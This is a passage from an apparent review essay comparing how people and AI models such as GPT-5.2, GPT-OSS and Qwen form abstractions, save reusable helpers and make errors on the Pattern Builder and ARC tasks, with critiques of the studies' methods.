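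Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik prefer to measure a concept's complexity by how quickly neural networks learn it than by the length of its formula. Networks learn "at least 4" faster than "at least 6 or at most 2", and natural languages have single words for meanings of the first kind but apparently not for the second. In a large set of such meanings, ease of learning predicted which ones were of the first kind much better than formula length did, and the order of difficulty was similar for two very different types of network. They don't fit the networks to people's answers, so the worry about tuning doesn't arise. But the method works only if the order of difficulty is the same for different learners, and they call this assumption a bet.

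The same difficulty affects the comparison between GPT-4 and the Bayesian model. The Bayesian model easily learned "a circle or blue, but not both" because its language has a single symbol for "exactly when". GPT-4 failed on all three rules of this type. We could rarely tell from people's labels alone whether they have such a symbol or build the rule from "and", "or" and "not".

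## Whether people and models save the same reusable abstractions

The "wudsy" data consist mostly of labels, so psychologists have to infer which building blocks people used. They have to infer less when people build things step by step and can save any part for later, because the saved parts show which abstractions people thought worth keeping. Researchers can give a language model the same task with the same option to save parts. In the most direct comparison of this kind, Hernandez Cano and colleagues conclude that people choose abstractions that will help with future tasks, and that neither the compression of past tasks nor a language model's inductive bias can account for these choices.

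### The Pattern Builder Task

In the Pattern Builder Task, participants see a target pattern of filled and empty cells on a 10 by 10 grid and must reproduce it exactly on a blank canvas. They start with six shapes: a blank grid, a horizontal line, a vertical line, a diagonal line, the outline of a square and a filled triangle. *Online library learning in human visual puzzle solving* (Zhao, Sansone and colleagues, 2026) lists only five because it leaves out the blank grid, which probably explains why one caption in the later paper also says five.

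Three of the seven operations combine two patterns, by adding them together, subtracting one from the other or keeping only the cells where they overlap. The other four change a single pattern, by swapping its filled and empty cells or by reflecting it from top to bottom, left to right or across the diagonal.

The first target in one experiment was a plus sign with arms two cells thick. The horizontal line fills the sixth row of the grid, so reflecting it from top to bottom gives a line in the fifth row, and adding the two lines gives a thick bar. Reflecting that bar across the diagonal gives a vertical bar, and adding the two bars, the fourth step, completes the plus.

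After any step, the participant can click a button to save the current pattern as a helper. The helper appears as a thumbnail and works like one of the original shapes in every later task, unless the participant deletes it. For example, someone who has saved an X can add it in one step whenever a target contains one. Helpers have no names, and the software stores identical patterns only once.

### Compression of past and future tasks

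To score a set of helpers $\mathcal{H}$ on a set of programs $\mathcal{P}$, the researchers use a quantity called compression utility:

$$\mathrm{CU}(\mathcal{H}, \mathcal{P}) = \sum_{h \in \mathcal{H}} |h| \cdot \mathrm{occ}(h, \mathcal{P})$$

Here $|h|$ is the size of a helper written out in the original language, and $\mathrm{occ}(h, \mathcal{P})$ is the number of programs that contain it. A helper gets no credit where it appears only inside a larger saved helper, so no part of a program is counted twice.

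Suppose a learner has solved two tasks, and both solutions contain helper A, of size 5, and a separate helper B, of size 3. Keeping A saves 10 and keeping B saves 6, so a learner who can keep only one should keep A. If the next four tasks use only B, the totals become 10 for A and 18 for B.

Retrospective compression chooses the helpers that score highest on the programs already written, which in this case means A. Prospective compression chooses the helpers with the highest expected score on all the programs, including those still to come:

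$$\mathcal{H}^* = \arg\max_{\mathcal{H}}\; \mathbb{E}_{P(\mathcal{P}^* \mid c_1, \dots, c_t)}\bigl[\mathrm{CU}(\mathcal{H}, \mathcal{P}^*)\bigr]$$

The tasks seen so far are $c_1$ to $c_t$, and $\mathcal{P}^*$ is the complete set of past and future solutions. The learner weights each possible future by how likely it seems after those tasks. In the example, a learner who is sure that B will appear in all four later tasks expects B to be worth 18. A is worth $10 + 20p$, where $p$ is the chance that any one later task uses it, so B is the better choice whenever $p$ is below 0.4. The learner only needs to expect that A will become less common, without foreseeing the later tasks in detail.

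A learner who expects later tasks to be just like earlier ones would choose the same helpers under both principles. For example, four more tasks like the first two would bring A to 30 and B to 18, leaving the ranking unchanged. *DreamCoder* takes the retrospective approach. It treats a library as a prior over the programs likely to solve tasks in a domain and learns that prior from tasks already solved, so the prior will mislead the learner if the tasks change.

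The formula leaves out the size of the helper. *Top-Down Synthesis for Library Learning* (Bowers, Olausson and colleagues, 2022) introduces Stitch, a tool that finds helpers much faster than DreamCoder's method. Stitch's score subtracts the size of the helper and of each call to it. If every symbol counts as 1, including each call, the two scoring methods give these results.

| | Helper A (size 5, in the first two tasks) | Helper B (size 3, in all six tasks) |
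|---|---|---|
| Size times uses, after two tasks | 10 | 6 |
| Size times uses, after six tasks | 10 | 18 |
| Minus storage and calls, after two tasks | 3 | 1 |
| Minus storage and calls, after six tasks | 3 | 9 |

Both formulas give the same ranking, but they score extra helpers differently. A helper of size 3 that appears in only one program gets 3 points from the simpler formula and −1 from the formula that counts storage and calls. An extra helper can never lower the score under the simpler formula, so it favors learners who save many helpers.

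Hernandez Cano and colleagues also prove that choosing the best single helper is NP-complete even when every program is a flat list of symbols, so no known method is fast in all cases. A helper that specifies more symbols is larger but matches fewer programs, and the learner has to weigh its size and its matches together. Neither people nor models can be expected to find the best library exactly, so both principles can only describe what people and models approximate.

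### Two sequences of targets

In the first experiment, participants saw 14 targets in a fixed order, and most were modified versions of earlier ones. For instance, the second target adds the square outline to the thick plus, and the third swaps the filled and empty cells of the second. Saving each finished target is a good strategy here, and retrospective compression should work well.

The second experiment had 16 targets in four groups of four. The targets in each group shared a hidden part, which was an X in the first group. One target added a basic shape to the part, another subtracted a shape from it, the third kept only its overlap with a shape, and the last inverted the part and then added a shape. The researchers made sure that no target in a group was a shortcut to another. The most useful thing to save was therefore the shared part, which participants made only as an intermediate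 step.

Six models attempted both sequences.

| Model | What it saves | How far it got |
|---|---|---|
| No library | Nothing; it searches for the shortest program from scratch each time | Ran out of its search budget at target 7 in the first experiment and target 9 in the second |
| Greedy | The finished pattern | Completed the first experiment, failed from target 9 in the second |
| Probabilistic | Each step of the solution, with a fixed probability | Failed on the last four targets of the first experiment |
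| Retrospective compression | The steps that best compress the solutions so far | Completed both |
| GPT-5.2 without history | The Python functions that it defines | Completed both |
| GPT-5.2 with history | The same, but it also sees the earlier targets | Completed both |

GPT-5.2 received each target as a table of ones and zeros, along with Python code for the shapes, the operations and any helper functions it had already written. The prompt forbade loops and filling in cells directly. When its program drew the wrong pattern, GPT-5.2 was shown the result and tried again, for up to five attempts. The researchers used low reasoning effort, which limits how much working the model writes out before it answers. They describe this as the minimal version of the GPT family that could complete all the targets.

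The researchers compared people only with the three models that finished both sequences. This left out the greedy model, although participants in the first experiment increasingly behaved like it.

### What people saved

The main text lists 30 participants in each experiment, but an appendix lists 26 and 25 after exclusions. For the first experiment, 30 is probably right, because Zhao and colleagues had earlier reported what appear to be the same data, and they recruited 34 people and excluded 4.

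| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Targets that people reproduced correctly | 92.4% | 81.9% |
| Helpers that people saved per target | 1.16 | 1.30 |
| People's average number of steps per target | 3.93 | 4.51 |
| Average number of steps without helpers | 8.64 | 9.56 |

Only two participants, both in the first experiment, never saved a helper. As the targets became more complicated, programs built only from the original shapes grew by 0.92 steps per target in the first experiment and 0.47 in the second, while people's solutions stayed at about three to five steps throughout. The step counts leave out failed attempts, which the researchers put at 3% of the total, although the success rates imply about 13%.

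In the first experiment, Zhao and colleagues found that helpers appeared in 21% of people's steps on the first target and 87% on the last. Among the people who saved helpers, the share who saved the finished target rose from 50.8% in the first half to 78.5% in the second. On the ninth target, 94% of them saved the same pattern.

People's effort also seems to depend on what they have already saved. Zhao and colleagues ran a search program that added each finished target to its language, and counted how many candidate programs it tried before finding a solution. That count predicted how long people took on each target (correlation 0.82), but the length of the program hardly did (−0.20). There were only 14 targets, in a fixed order, so something else that changed alongside the count could explain the correlation. Still, the result is consistent with people searching through combinations of saved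 parts.

The main comparison in the later paper uses a measure the researchers call corpus compression. At each point in the sequence, they take the helpers that people saved most often, as many as the average library held at that point, and score them on the solutions to every target, including those people hadn't yet reached. For reference, they also score an "oracle" that chooses helpers with hindsight.

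In the first experiment, the helpers saved by people and by the retrospective model scored close to the oracle. GPT-5.2's helpers scored lower than people's, though some were the same regular shapes that people saved. In the second experiment, people's helpers again scored close to the oracle, but those of the retrospective model and both versions of GPT-5.2 scored lower. The paper shows these comparisons as curves, without a statistical test or a numerical estimate of the gap.

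Participants' libraries also differed between the experiments. In the first, they came to consist largely of finished targets, and in the second they leaned towards the shared parts. A learner who always or never saved the finished pattern could not have produced both results. This is the paper's strongest evidence that people adapt what they save to the tasks they meet, because it doesn't depend on how well any model works.

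### Does GPT-5.2 stand for human inductive bias?

The conclusion about inductive bias holds only if GPT-5.2 shares people's preferences in this task. There is some reason to doubt this, because GPT-4 produced more complex patterns than people did in the chain experiments on smaller grids.

GPT-5.2 can save abstractions differently from people. Target 14 of the first experiment is target 7 minus target 8, so a person who has saved both can build it in one step. GPT-5.2's published program for target 14 contains twelve helper functions, two of which draw exactly the same pictures as two others but in more steps. The interface that people used would have stored each picture once.

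In the second experiment, GPT-5.2 did save the X that the first group of targets shares. The fourth target is the inverted X with the vertical line added, which takes two steps from a saved X. GPT-5.2 instead inverted the X and then wrote a separate helper to fill in each of the two missing cells, and neither helper is likely to be useful again.

*LLM Library Learning Fails* (2025), a case study of a theorem-proving system called LEGO-Prover, distinguishes breaking a task into parts from building a library, whose parts must be reusable. The one-cell helpers break a task into parts, and so do many functions in ordinary Python, because programmers also define functions to make code easier to read. In *Library Learning Doesn't*, Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2024) found that LEGO-Prover and a second system built on language models hardly ever reused the functions they saved for mathematics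 problems. Their follow-up experiments suggested that the systems' better scores came mainly from correcting mistakes and from agreement among repeated answers. Those systems are old and nobody compared them with people, but the results suggest that a model can write many functions without choosing them for reuse.

The instructions may also have made a difference. GPT-5.2 was told that helpers would carry forward and that it could reuse them, but it was not asked for helpers that would be useful later. The prompt without history also didn't mention that the targets formed a sequence. The prompt with history included the earlier targets and whether GPT-5.2 had built them correctly, but not the earlier solutions, contrary to the main text. GPT-5.2 would have had to use tables of ones and zeros and whatever helpers it still had to work out that four targets shared a part.

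People saw pictures, practised in a tutorial and then took a quiz that included a question on how helpers persist. Rebuilding a pattern also took them time and clicks, which gave them a good reason to save it, while GPT-5.2 had no comparable reason. But GPT-5.2 had several attempts at each target and received feedback on its errors, whereas people could submit only once. The paper contradicts itself on whether people received any feedback.

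GPT-5.2's libraries were smaller than people's on average, and the scoring formula favors larger libraries because it adds up savings without subtracting the storage that helpers take up. Scoring the same number of helpers for every learner corrects for this only if GPT-5.2's runs together produced enough different helpers. Otherwise, its total has fewer terms than the human total. A score that subtracts storage, like the one Bowers and colleagues use, would show whether the extra human helpers saved more than they took to store.

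One model tested at low reasoning effort is also a narrow basis for a claim about inductive bias in general. With more effort, GPT-5.2 might have compared several ways of dividing up a pattern before choosing one, but its helpers might then have reflected deliberate planning as well as the bias it acquired in pretraining. Low effort makes some sense if the aim is to capture quick, unplanned preferences. A model with no training after pretraining would perhaps suit that aim better, though it might not be able to finish the task.

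Researchers could get a better measure of human bias by showing each target to new participants who see no other targets and asking which parts they would save. These choices would reveal any preference for certain shapes without influence from the sequence. Researchers could then compare the helpers that participants saved in the actual experiments with both these choices and GPT-5.2's.

Another experiment suggests that people and language models differ in how they reuse abstractions. *Building, Reusing, and Generalizing Abstract Representations from Concrete Sequences* tested both on recalling sequences that contain variables, which are slots that different items can fill. Language models were worse than people at transferring a variable to new sequences. A model that learns chunks and variables step by step assigned the sequences probabilities that correlated with people's recall times.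 The task tested memory, though, and people didn't choose what to save.

### Were people planning ahead?

The evidence that people look ahead is indirect, because Hernandez Cano and colleagues didn't build a prospective learner. They define prospective compression as a principle and leave open how a learner would predict future tasks. They argue that people's helpers suit later targets better than the other models' helpers do, but a helper can be useful later even if nobody predicted it.

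An invented example shows where the two principles should differ. Suppose the shared part in a group has size 5 and each target combines it with a basic shape of size 1. After the first target, the finished pattern scores 6 and the shared part scores 5, so a retrospective learner that keeps one helper per target, which is close to people's average, saves the finished pattern. After the second target, the shared part has appeared twice and scores 10, while each finished pattern still scores 6, so the learner saves the shared part. In this idealised case, looking backwards delays saving the shared part by one target per group.

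In the experiment, people's helpers were consistently better than the retrospective model's, and the gap seems larger than a delay of one target would produce. The model may also have missed some shared parts because it can only save steps from its own solutions, and the shortest program it finds for a pattern need not include the part the designers had in mind. If that happened often, the gap partly reflects the model's search and not only a difference in foresight.

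The first target of each group is therefore the most informative, because nothing in the new group has repeated yet. If people learn to anticipate what will be shared, they should save the shared part on the first target more often in the fourth group than in the first. Hernandez Cano and colleagues predict that people's helpers will move towards the intended ones over the sequence, and they show examples of individual libraries with this tendency. A score for first targets alone would test the prediction more directly than a score for the entire library.

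Even then, people who habitually save most of their intermediate steps might save the shared part without thinking about later targets. Zhao and colleagues found that people saved a lot early on, averaging 2.28 helpers on the first target and 2.43 on the fourth, where the diagonal first became useful. The probabilistic model was meant to capture something like this habit, but it failed on the last targets of the first experiment, so it was dropped from the comparison.

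A preference for symmetrical shapes could also produce the difference between the two experiments. Every target in the first experiment combines a thick plus, a square outline and an X, which all look the same after any of the reflections, so the finished targets are symmetrical too. In the second experiment, at least one target is lopsided because its vertical line sits just to the right of centre, but the X in that group is symmetrical. Somebody who likes to save symmetrical patterns would tend to keep the finished targets in the first experiment and the X in the second. I doubt that symmetry explains all sixteen targets, but it is hard to dismiss, because when Zhao and colleagues let people build whatever they liked in the first experiment, many of the patterns were symmetrical, such as one that its creator named "Fireflower".

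Pooling participants may also make people look more far-sighted than most of them were. The human score comes from the helpers that were most popular across the group, so a useless pattern that one person saved drops out of the list, even though it took up space in that person's library. Hernandez Cano and colleagues reasonably chose this method to separate a common strategy from noise, but the retrospective model makes the same choices every time and has no noise to average away.

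### Robot programs, melodies and drawings

Earlier experiments suggest what else might explain people's choices. In *Exploring the hierarchical structure of human plans via program generation*, Correa, Sanborn and colleagues (2023) used Lightbot, a game in which the player writes a program that makes a robot walk around a grid and switch on lights. Programs can include subroutines, which are saved sequences of instructions much like helpers, except that players used them within a single task. Using the same kind of task, Sanborn, Bourgin and colleagues (2018) had found in *Representational efficiency outweighs action efficiency in human program induction* that people care more about keeping the program compact than about minimizing the robot's actions.

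Correa and colleagues found that compactness alone didn't explain which programs people wrote. In one of their examples, two programs each have 13 instructions. The first makes a robot take 18 actions and uses one subroutine (walk three times, then switch on the light) three times. The second takes only 15 actions but uses its subroutine twice. The programs are equally short and the second takes fewer actions, yet people wrote the first more often. To explain this, the researchers proposed a prior in which each use of a subroutine makes further uses more likely. It predicted people's programs better than description length did.

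This matters for the Pattern Builder result because Correa and colleagues' prior depends only on what has happened so far. A learner who favours parts that have already come up several times, more strongly than compression alone would justify, may end up with small parts that keep being useful, including some that a far-sighted learner would choose. Hernandez Cano and colleagues tested one kind of backward-looking learner, and their result does not rule out others.

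Zhou, Nagy and colleagues (2026), in *Path-dependent program induction under resource constraints explains human sequence learning*, built a more elaborate backward-looking learner and tested it on 96 people. Each person learned five melodies, in segments of about 15 notes. They reproduced each segment with visual cues, then recalled it from memory, and finally made up a continuation of the melody. The model treats a melody as the output of short programs. For example, "go up three steps from D" produces the notes D, E, F and G. It keeps one library for the current melody and another for all melodies, and the chance that it proposes a program $\pi$ is proportional to

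$$n_{\text{loc}}(\pi) + \alpha_{\text{loc}}\, n_{\text{glob}}(\pi) + \alpha_{\text{loc}}\,\alpha_{\text{glob}}\, H(\pi)$$

where $n_{\text{loc}}$ and $n_{\text{glob}}$ count how often each library has used the program, $H$ is the probability of inventing it from scratch, and the two $\alpha$ values set how readily the learner looks beyond the current melody. Take an invented case in which a program has served twice in this melody and four times in others, and $\alpha_{\text{loc}}$ is 0.5. It gets a weight of 4 from past use, while a program that the learner has never used gets less than 0.5 as long as $\alpha_{\text{glob}}$ is no more than 1.

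The two-library model best fitted the recall of 53 of the 96 participants. A model with one shared library was best for 21, a fixed grammar with no library for 17, and two models that only repeat notes or chunks for 5. People's mistakes were usually simplifications, and they paused where the model starts a new program. The libraries that Zhou and colleagues inferred from a person's recall also predicted the continuations that person made up better than the other models did. The evidence about individuals is weaker than the group result, since the correlation between predicted and actual error rates for the continuations was only 0.23.

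Counting past uses worked well here without predicting what came next. But a melody's later segments tend to resemble its earlier ones, so retrospective and prospective compression should choose much the same abstractions, as in the first Pattern Builder experiment. Zhou and colleagues did not include a model that predicts how tasks will change.

Experience can also change people's biases quickly. Tian, Kryven and colleagues (2020), in *Learning abstract structure for drawing by efficient motor program induction*, had about a hundred people copy "letters" from an invented alien alphabet on a touchscreen. One group practised on figures made of vertical arrangements and the other on horizontal ones, such as dumbbells. After 20 practice figures, both groups copied the same 18 ambiguous figures, mixed in with 16 more practice figures. The first group tended to draw each vertical line and then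 the objects on it, and nobody in the second group used that strategy. When new participants got test figures turned on their side, the vertically trained group's preference for vertical movements turned with the figures, so they had learned a procedure for that kind of figure and not just a habit of moving the finger up and down.

Tian and colleagues trained a DreamCoder-style learner on the same two sets of figures. The version trained on one group's figures matched that group's drawings better than the version trained on the other group's. So 36 practice figures were enough to give people and the library learner similar new preferences. A language model that starts each task with the same preferences would miss that change. GPT-5.2 could use earlier helpers, but the experiments with it don't show whether its preferences about what to save shifted with experience as people's did.

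The library learner's fit improved when the researchers added a penalty for hand movement, with weights they estimated from participants' own strokes. Without this penalty, the model assigns equal probability to every stroke order consistent with a program, while people prefer to start near the top left and make short movements. Even the combined model was less similar to people than people in the same group were to each other.

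The Pattern Builder Task also requires this kind of effort. Saving a helper takes one click, and finding it again among a growing row of thumbnails takes a little longer each time. None of the six models accounts for the click or the search time, so some of the difference between people's libraries and the models' could come from the interface.

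## Whether people and models make the same mistakes

The Pattern Builder experiments compared the parts that people and GPT-5.2 saved on the way to a right answer. Comparing wrong answers is often more informative, because a puzzle usually has one right answer and many wrong ones.

Suppose 60% of people solve a puzzle, 20% give the same wrong answer, and the rest give various other wrong answers. Two models also solve it 60% of the time. One shares people's bias and gives the popular wrong answer 20% of the time. The other doesn't, and spreads its mistakes evenly over 40 wrong answers, including the popular one, so it gives each 1% of the time. We can't distinguish the models by a correct answer, because both give it equally often. But the model that shares people's bias is 20 times as likely to give the popular wrong answer.

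A shared mistake is weaker evidence of a shared inductive bias if the examples point so strongly to a wrong rule that almost any learner would adopt it. It therefore helps to compare several learners and find out which rule each one used.

### ARC and H-ARC

The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which François Chollet published in 2019, suits this kind of comparison because solvers construct their answers instead of picking one from a list. Each task usually shows two to five pairs of coloured grids, and a hidden rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The solver then sees a new first grid and has to build its partner cell by cell. In one task, the rule is to recolour every shape blue except the least common one, which becomes red.

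Chollet meant the ARC tasks to require only knowledge that people may be born with, about objects, number and basic geometry. He deliberately left out language (Mitchell, Palmarini and Moskvichev, 2023, *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks*). ARC is therefore based on the assumption that people share certain inductive biases, and that these are enough to find the intended rule.

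In *H-ARC*, LeGris, Vong and colleagues (2024) collected the largest set of human answers. They recruited 1,729 people online and usually gave each person five of the 800 public tasks, so that 10 to 12 people tried each task. Participants had three attempts at a task and learned after each one only whether it was right. On the 400 "training" tasks, they were right 59.9% of the time at the first attempt and 76.2% within three. On the 400 harder "evaluation" tasks, the figures were 47.8% and 64.2%. Of the 800 tasks, 790 were solved by at least one person. The software recorded every click, and participants described their solutions in words.

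Accuracy on these tasks doesn't always reflect whether the solver found the rule. When Mitchell and colleagues gave very simple ARC-style tasks to a version of GPT-4 that accepts images, it sometimes described the right output grid after stating a wrong rule, and sometimes stated the right rule but described a wrong grid. Most studies assume that accuracy is a good guide to competence, so *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025) compares three reasoning models with people, varying the reasoning effort and whether the tasks appear as text or pictures.

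### Early comparisons of errors

Early studies found that people's errors made sense and machines' errors mostly didn't. *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (2023) introduced a set of simpler tasks grouped by concept, such as "inside and outside". Many human errors were careless slips, such as an output grid one row too large. Some people gave up and copied the input, and others clearly grasped the concept but applied it slightly wrongly. The errors of GPT-4 and the two programs that won a public ARC competition were harder to categorise.

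In *Do large language models solve ARC visual analogies like people do?* (2024), Opiełka, Rosenbusch and colleagues wrote even simpler tasks, with a single example each, for museum visitors aged 3 to 76 and about two dozen language models. Young children and models often copied one of the grids, which older visitors did much less. People's other errors tended to be near misses, while the models' other errors tended to come from combining the grids cell by cell. In one case a model seemed to have subtracted colour codes, with purple (6) minus teal (4) giving orange (2).

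The models received the grids as tables of numbers, which may have encouraged arithmetic. Opiełka and colleagues doubt that this is the whole explanation, because a version of GPT-4 that also received a picture made many errors of the same kind. However, that version still received the numbers, so they may have encouraged arithmetic there too.

Two of these tasks tested inductive bias in the strict sense, because each had two valid solutions. One solution used a spatial idea such as inside and outside, and the other deleted certain rows or columns. People who solved the tasks used the spatial idea in 115 of 141 answers, and the models used it in one of seven. Seven answers are too few to say much about the models, but the experiment would be worth repeating because current models solve many more tasks.

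In 2024 LeGris and colleagues compared people's wrong answers with those of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and of a system that had GPT-4o write thousands of programs per task. On average, wrong grids from all three differed from the correct grid in about 19% of cells, while a human error and a machine error on the same task differed in about 25% of cells. They concluded that the human and machine errors were "of a different nature".

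That conclusion seems too strong. Two wrong grids that each differ from the correct one in 19% of cells, with no overlap, would differ from each other in 38%. The 25% figure suggests that people and machines often went wrong in the same places. The researchers didn't report how much two people's errors on the same task differed, so we can't tell whether 25% is unusual.

### From a wrong answer back to a rule

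Comparing grids cell by cell reveals little about the rules behind them. LeGris, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale*, try to recover a rule for each wrong answer. Their approach resembles work from the 1970s that traced children's arithmetic mistakes to small faults in a correct procedure. Other researchers evolve one program to predict many people's choices, but here each wrong answer gets programs of its own. The procedure has four steps:

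1. The researchers discard answers that probably don't reflect a rule. These are grids within two cells of the correct one, copies of a grid shown in the task, and blank grids, and together they make up 18% of the wrong answers.
2. For each task they take a program that implements the correct rule, written in a DSL of 160 functions that Michael Hodel designed for solving ARC. Hodel wrote the programs for the training tasks. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote programs for 361 of the evaluation tasks, and the researchers left out the tasks where it failed.
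3. Another Gemini model receives the DSL, the task, the correct program and one wrong answer, and proposes changes to at most two, four or eight lines. It can replace lines but not add any. The researchers collect 15 proposals for each distinct wrong answer.
4. Software applies the changes, deletes lines that no longer affect the result, and runs the program on the test grid. The researchers keep the program only if it reproduces the wrong answer, allowing for two stray cells in all but the smallest grids.

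The procedure reproduced 49.1% of the 7,402 wrong answers that remained after the first step. Those answers came from 1,387 people. Two different programs typically produced each reproduced error, and the closest one differed from the correct program by fewer than three lines on average.

The researchers also tried every possible single-line change to Hodel's programs, more than 16 million. These changes reproduced 25.8% of the wrong answers on the training tasks, about half as many as Gemini's proposals did. Gemini also found 89% of the single-line programs that matched a human answer, so it seems to miss few simple explanations.

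Running the programs rules out those that don't produce the person's answer, but it can't show that the person followed the rule in a program that does. Gemini sees the answer before it proposes a program, so a match explains the answer after the fact rather than predicting it. In the earlier work on list functions, a program that agreed with some of a person's answers also predicted that person's other answers. This check isn't possible on ARC because each person worked on only one test grid per task. The descriptions that participants wrote could provide another check if Gemini didn't see them, but its prompt has a place for them, so it may have.

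It would also help to know how often the procedure finds a program for a meaningless answer, such as a real wrong answer with some of its shapes moved at random. The 49.1% would be much more impressive if that rate were 5% than if it were 40%.

### What people's wrong rules look like

On average, the programs behind people's errors were 19.1% shorter than the correct programs on the training tasks and 24.3% shorter on the evaluation tasks. Because the procedure can shorten a program but not lengthen it, the researchers also ran it on correct answers as a control. Those programs were only 5.2% shorter on the training tasks and 2.7% shorter on the evaluation tasks. In one task, the solver has to find which of eight rotations and reflections of a pattern fits the surrounding cells. Some people seem to have used the same one regardless of the surrounding cells, which made 14 lines of the correct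 program unnecessary.

People may well prefer simple rules, but this control is weaker than it looks. To produce the correct grid, a program has to keep most of what the correct program does. Wrong answers often come from replacing a calculated value with a fixed one, which makes the lines that calculated it redundant. Random changes that break a program might therefore shorten it too. The 16 million single-line changes would be a better control, because the researchers could measure how much those shorten the programs on average. The procedure also can't add lines, so errors people made by overcomplicating a rule are probably in the unexplained half.

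Running a recovered program on the examples the person saw shows how many of them it explains. For 22.6% of the reproduced errors, the program fitted at least one example. LeGris and colleagues interpret this as satisficing, Herbert Simon's term for settling on an option that is good enough. But for the other 77.4%, the program fitted none of the examples, and few people would settle for such a rule. Some people may have found a better rule and then misapplied it to the test grid. In other cases, the recovered program may produce the person's answer using a different rule from theirs.

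The 22.6% includes 1.7% where the program fitted all the examples but gave a different answer on the test grid. Only these errors, about 60 in all, show inductive bias as psychologists define it, because the person's rule fitted the examples as well as the intended rule did. Most mistakes on ARC reveal more about how people search for a rule and when they stop searching than about which of two rules they prefer when both fit the examples.

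Programs that fitted only some of the examples tended to fit the early ones. On the training tasks, 41.0% fitted only the first example or the first few, and 17.0% only the last. An exact Bayesian learner would ignore the order, so people may have formed a rule from the first examples and not checked it against the rest. Alternatively, the designers may have put simple examples first, in which case a rule that ignores a later exception would fit the early examples anyway. Showing the examples in random order would separate the two explanations.

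Another Gemini model sorted the errors on the training tasks into kinds.

| Kind of error | Share of reproduced errors | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong feature or value | 45.2% | Colouring the rightmost shape red instead of the least common one |
| Missing steps | 11.9% | Repeating a pattern four times without rotating the copies |
| Wrong transformation | 10.8% | Reflecting the copies instead of rotating them |
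| Four other kinds together | about 10% | Applying the rule to only part of the grid |
| No recognisable relation to the correct rule | 22.3% | |

The rightmost shape is an appealing choice because it was the red one in the first two examples, though not in the third. LeGris and colleagues compare such errors to attribute substitution, in which people replace a hard question with an easier one.

The category is broad, though, and covers any correct operation with the wrong input. Changing an input is also one of the easiest ways to edit a line of code, and it comes first in the prompt's list of permitted changes, so Gemini's way of editing programs may account for some of the 45.2%. To test the sorting, the researchers damaged correct programs in known ways and put the resulting grids through the whole procedure, which assigned the right kind to 76.4% of 148 errors. Some of the failures occurred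 because two different programs can draw the same wrong grid. This ambiguity is an even bigger problem with human errors, because nobody knows the true program.

### Reasoning models at different levels of effort

LeGris and colleagues then applied the procedure to two open models that write out long reasoning before they answer, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-27B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B. They ran GPT-OSS at low, medium and high reasoning effort, and collected ten answers per task from each model and setting on the 400 training tasks.

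The table covers all the training tasks on which each learner made errors, except in the last column, which uses 56 tasks that every learner got wrong at least once. That column scores simple classifiers that researchers trained to tell human from machine errors by which functions the error program had gained or lost. The score is the chance that a classifier rates a random machine error as more machine-like than a random human error on the same task, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

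| Learner | Correct at first attempt | Error programs shorter than controls by | Errors fitting at least one example | Errors of no recognisable kind | Classifier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 59.9% | 13.9 points | 23.8% | 22.3% | |
| GPT-OSS, low effort | 25.0% | 24.5 points | 15.8% | 33.4% | 0.74–0.77 |
| GPT-OSS, medium effort | 51.0% | 21.1 points | 21.4% | 22.8% | 0.68–0.69 |
| GPT-OSS, high effort | 72.3% | 15.3 points | 39.7% | 9.7% | 0.57–0.63 |
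| Qwen3.5-27B | 80.6% | 14.7 points | 40.9% | 9.6% | 0.58–0.61 |

Both models oversimplified at every setting, and the weaker settings did so more. The comparison between GPT-OSS's three settings is the most convincing part of this result, because only the amount of reasoning changed. A model that makes fewer errors makes them on harder tasks, which could distort the comparison. However, the order was the same on the 56 shared tasks. On those tasks, the error programs were 29.3 points shorter than the controls at low effort, 23.3 at medium and 18.6 at high. LeGris and colleagues conclude that limited resources lead both people and models to simpler rules. The evidence for people is less direct, because nobody varied how long they could think.

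Which setting is most like people depends on the measure. The strongest settings are closest on simplicity. Medium effort is closest on accuracy, on how often errors fit an example and on how many errors are of no recognisable kind. At medium effort, the model also chose the wrong feature about as often as people did (45.7% against 45.2%). But the classifiers distinguished GPT-OSS's errors from people's more easily at medium effort than at high effort. Two groups can make the same kinds of error in the same proportions and still make different errors on any particular task.

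The low scores for the strongest settings are weaker evidence of human-likeness than they appear, because the classifiers had few errors to learn from. There were 197 from Qwen and 236 from GPT-OSS at high effort, compared with 714 at medium effort and 991 at low. The researchers warn against attributing the differences between settings to accuracy alone. With all the settings pooled, the classifiers scored 0.65 to 0.69, so they could tell human from machine errors, but not well.

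Even that modest score may be partly an artifact of the procedure. Gemini 3 Pro proposed the programs for human errors on these tasks, but it was no longer available for the machine errors, so the researchers used Gemini 3.5 Flash. If the two models edit programs differently, the classifiers could partly have learned to tell one Gemini model from the other. The effect can't be large, because otherwise the classifiers would have done better with Qwen and with GPT-OSS at high effort.

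The models added arithmetic functions, such as doubling a number, in 10% to 16% of their errors, compared with about 5% for people. This may be a weaker form of the tendency that Opiełka and colleagues saw, and these models also read the grids as numbers. People more often skipped a single drawing or recolouring step (about 12% of their errors, compared with 2% to 9% for the models).

GPT-OSS's errors on ARC were easiest to tell from people's when the model ran at low reasoning effort. This matters for the Pattern Builder experiments, where GPT-5.2 also ran at low effort. These results give no reason to think that a model doing little reasoning resembles a person answering quickly. They may not carry over to Pattern Builder, though, because GPT-5.2 is a different model and saving helpers is a different task from answering ARC problems.

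### Which tasks are hard

Different tasks were also hard for people and for models. Across the 400 training tasks, the rank correlation between people's success rates and those of each model setting was 0.30 to 0.34, compared with 0.49 to 0.82 between model settings. Part of the agreement between model settings is unsurprising, since three of the four use the same model.

Human success rates on single tasks are noisy because only about 12 people attempted each one. A rough calculation, based on how much the measured rates vary between tasks, suggests that even a perfect predictor of the true rates would correlate with the measured ones at about 0.85, so noise alone can't explain a correlation near 0.3. The training tasks and their solutions have been public since 2019, so Qwen and GPT-OSS may also have seen them before, which would make some tasks easy for reasons unrelated to the rule. LeGris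 and colleagues suggest that people and reasoning models may have different inductive biases when they search for rules.

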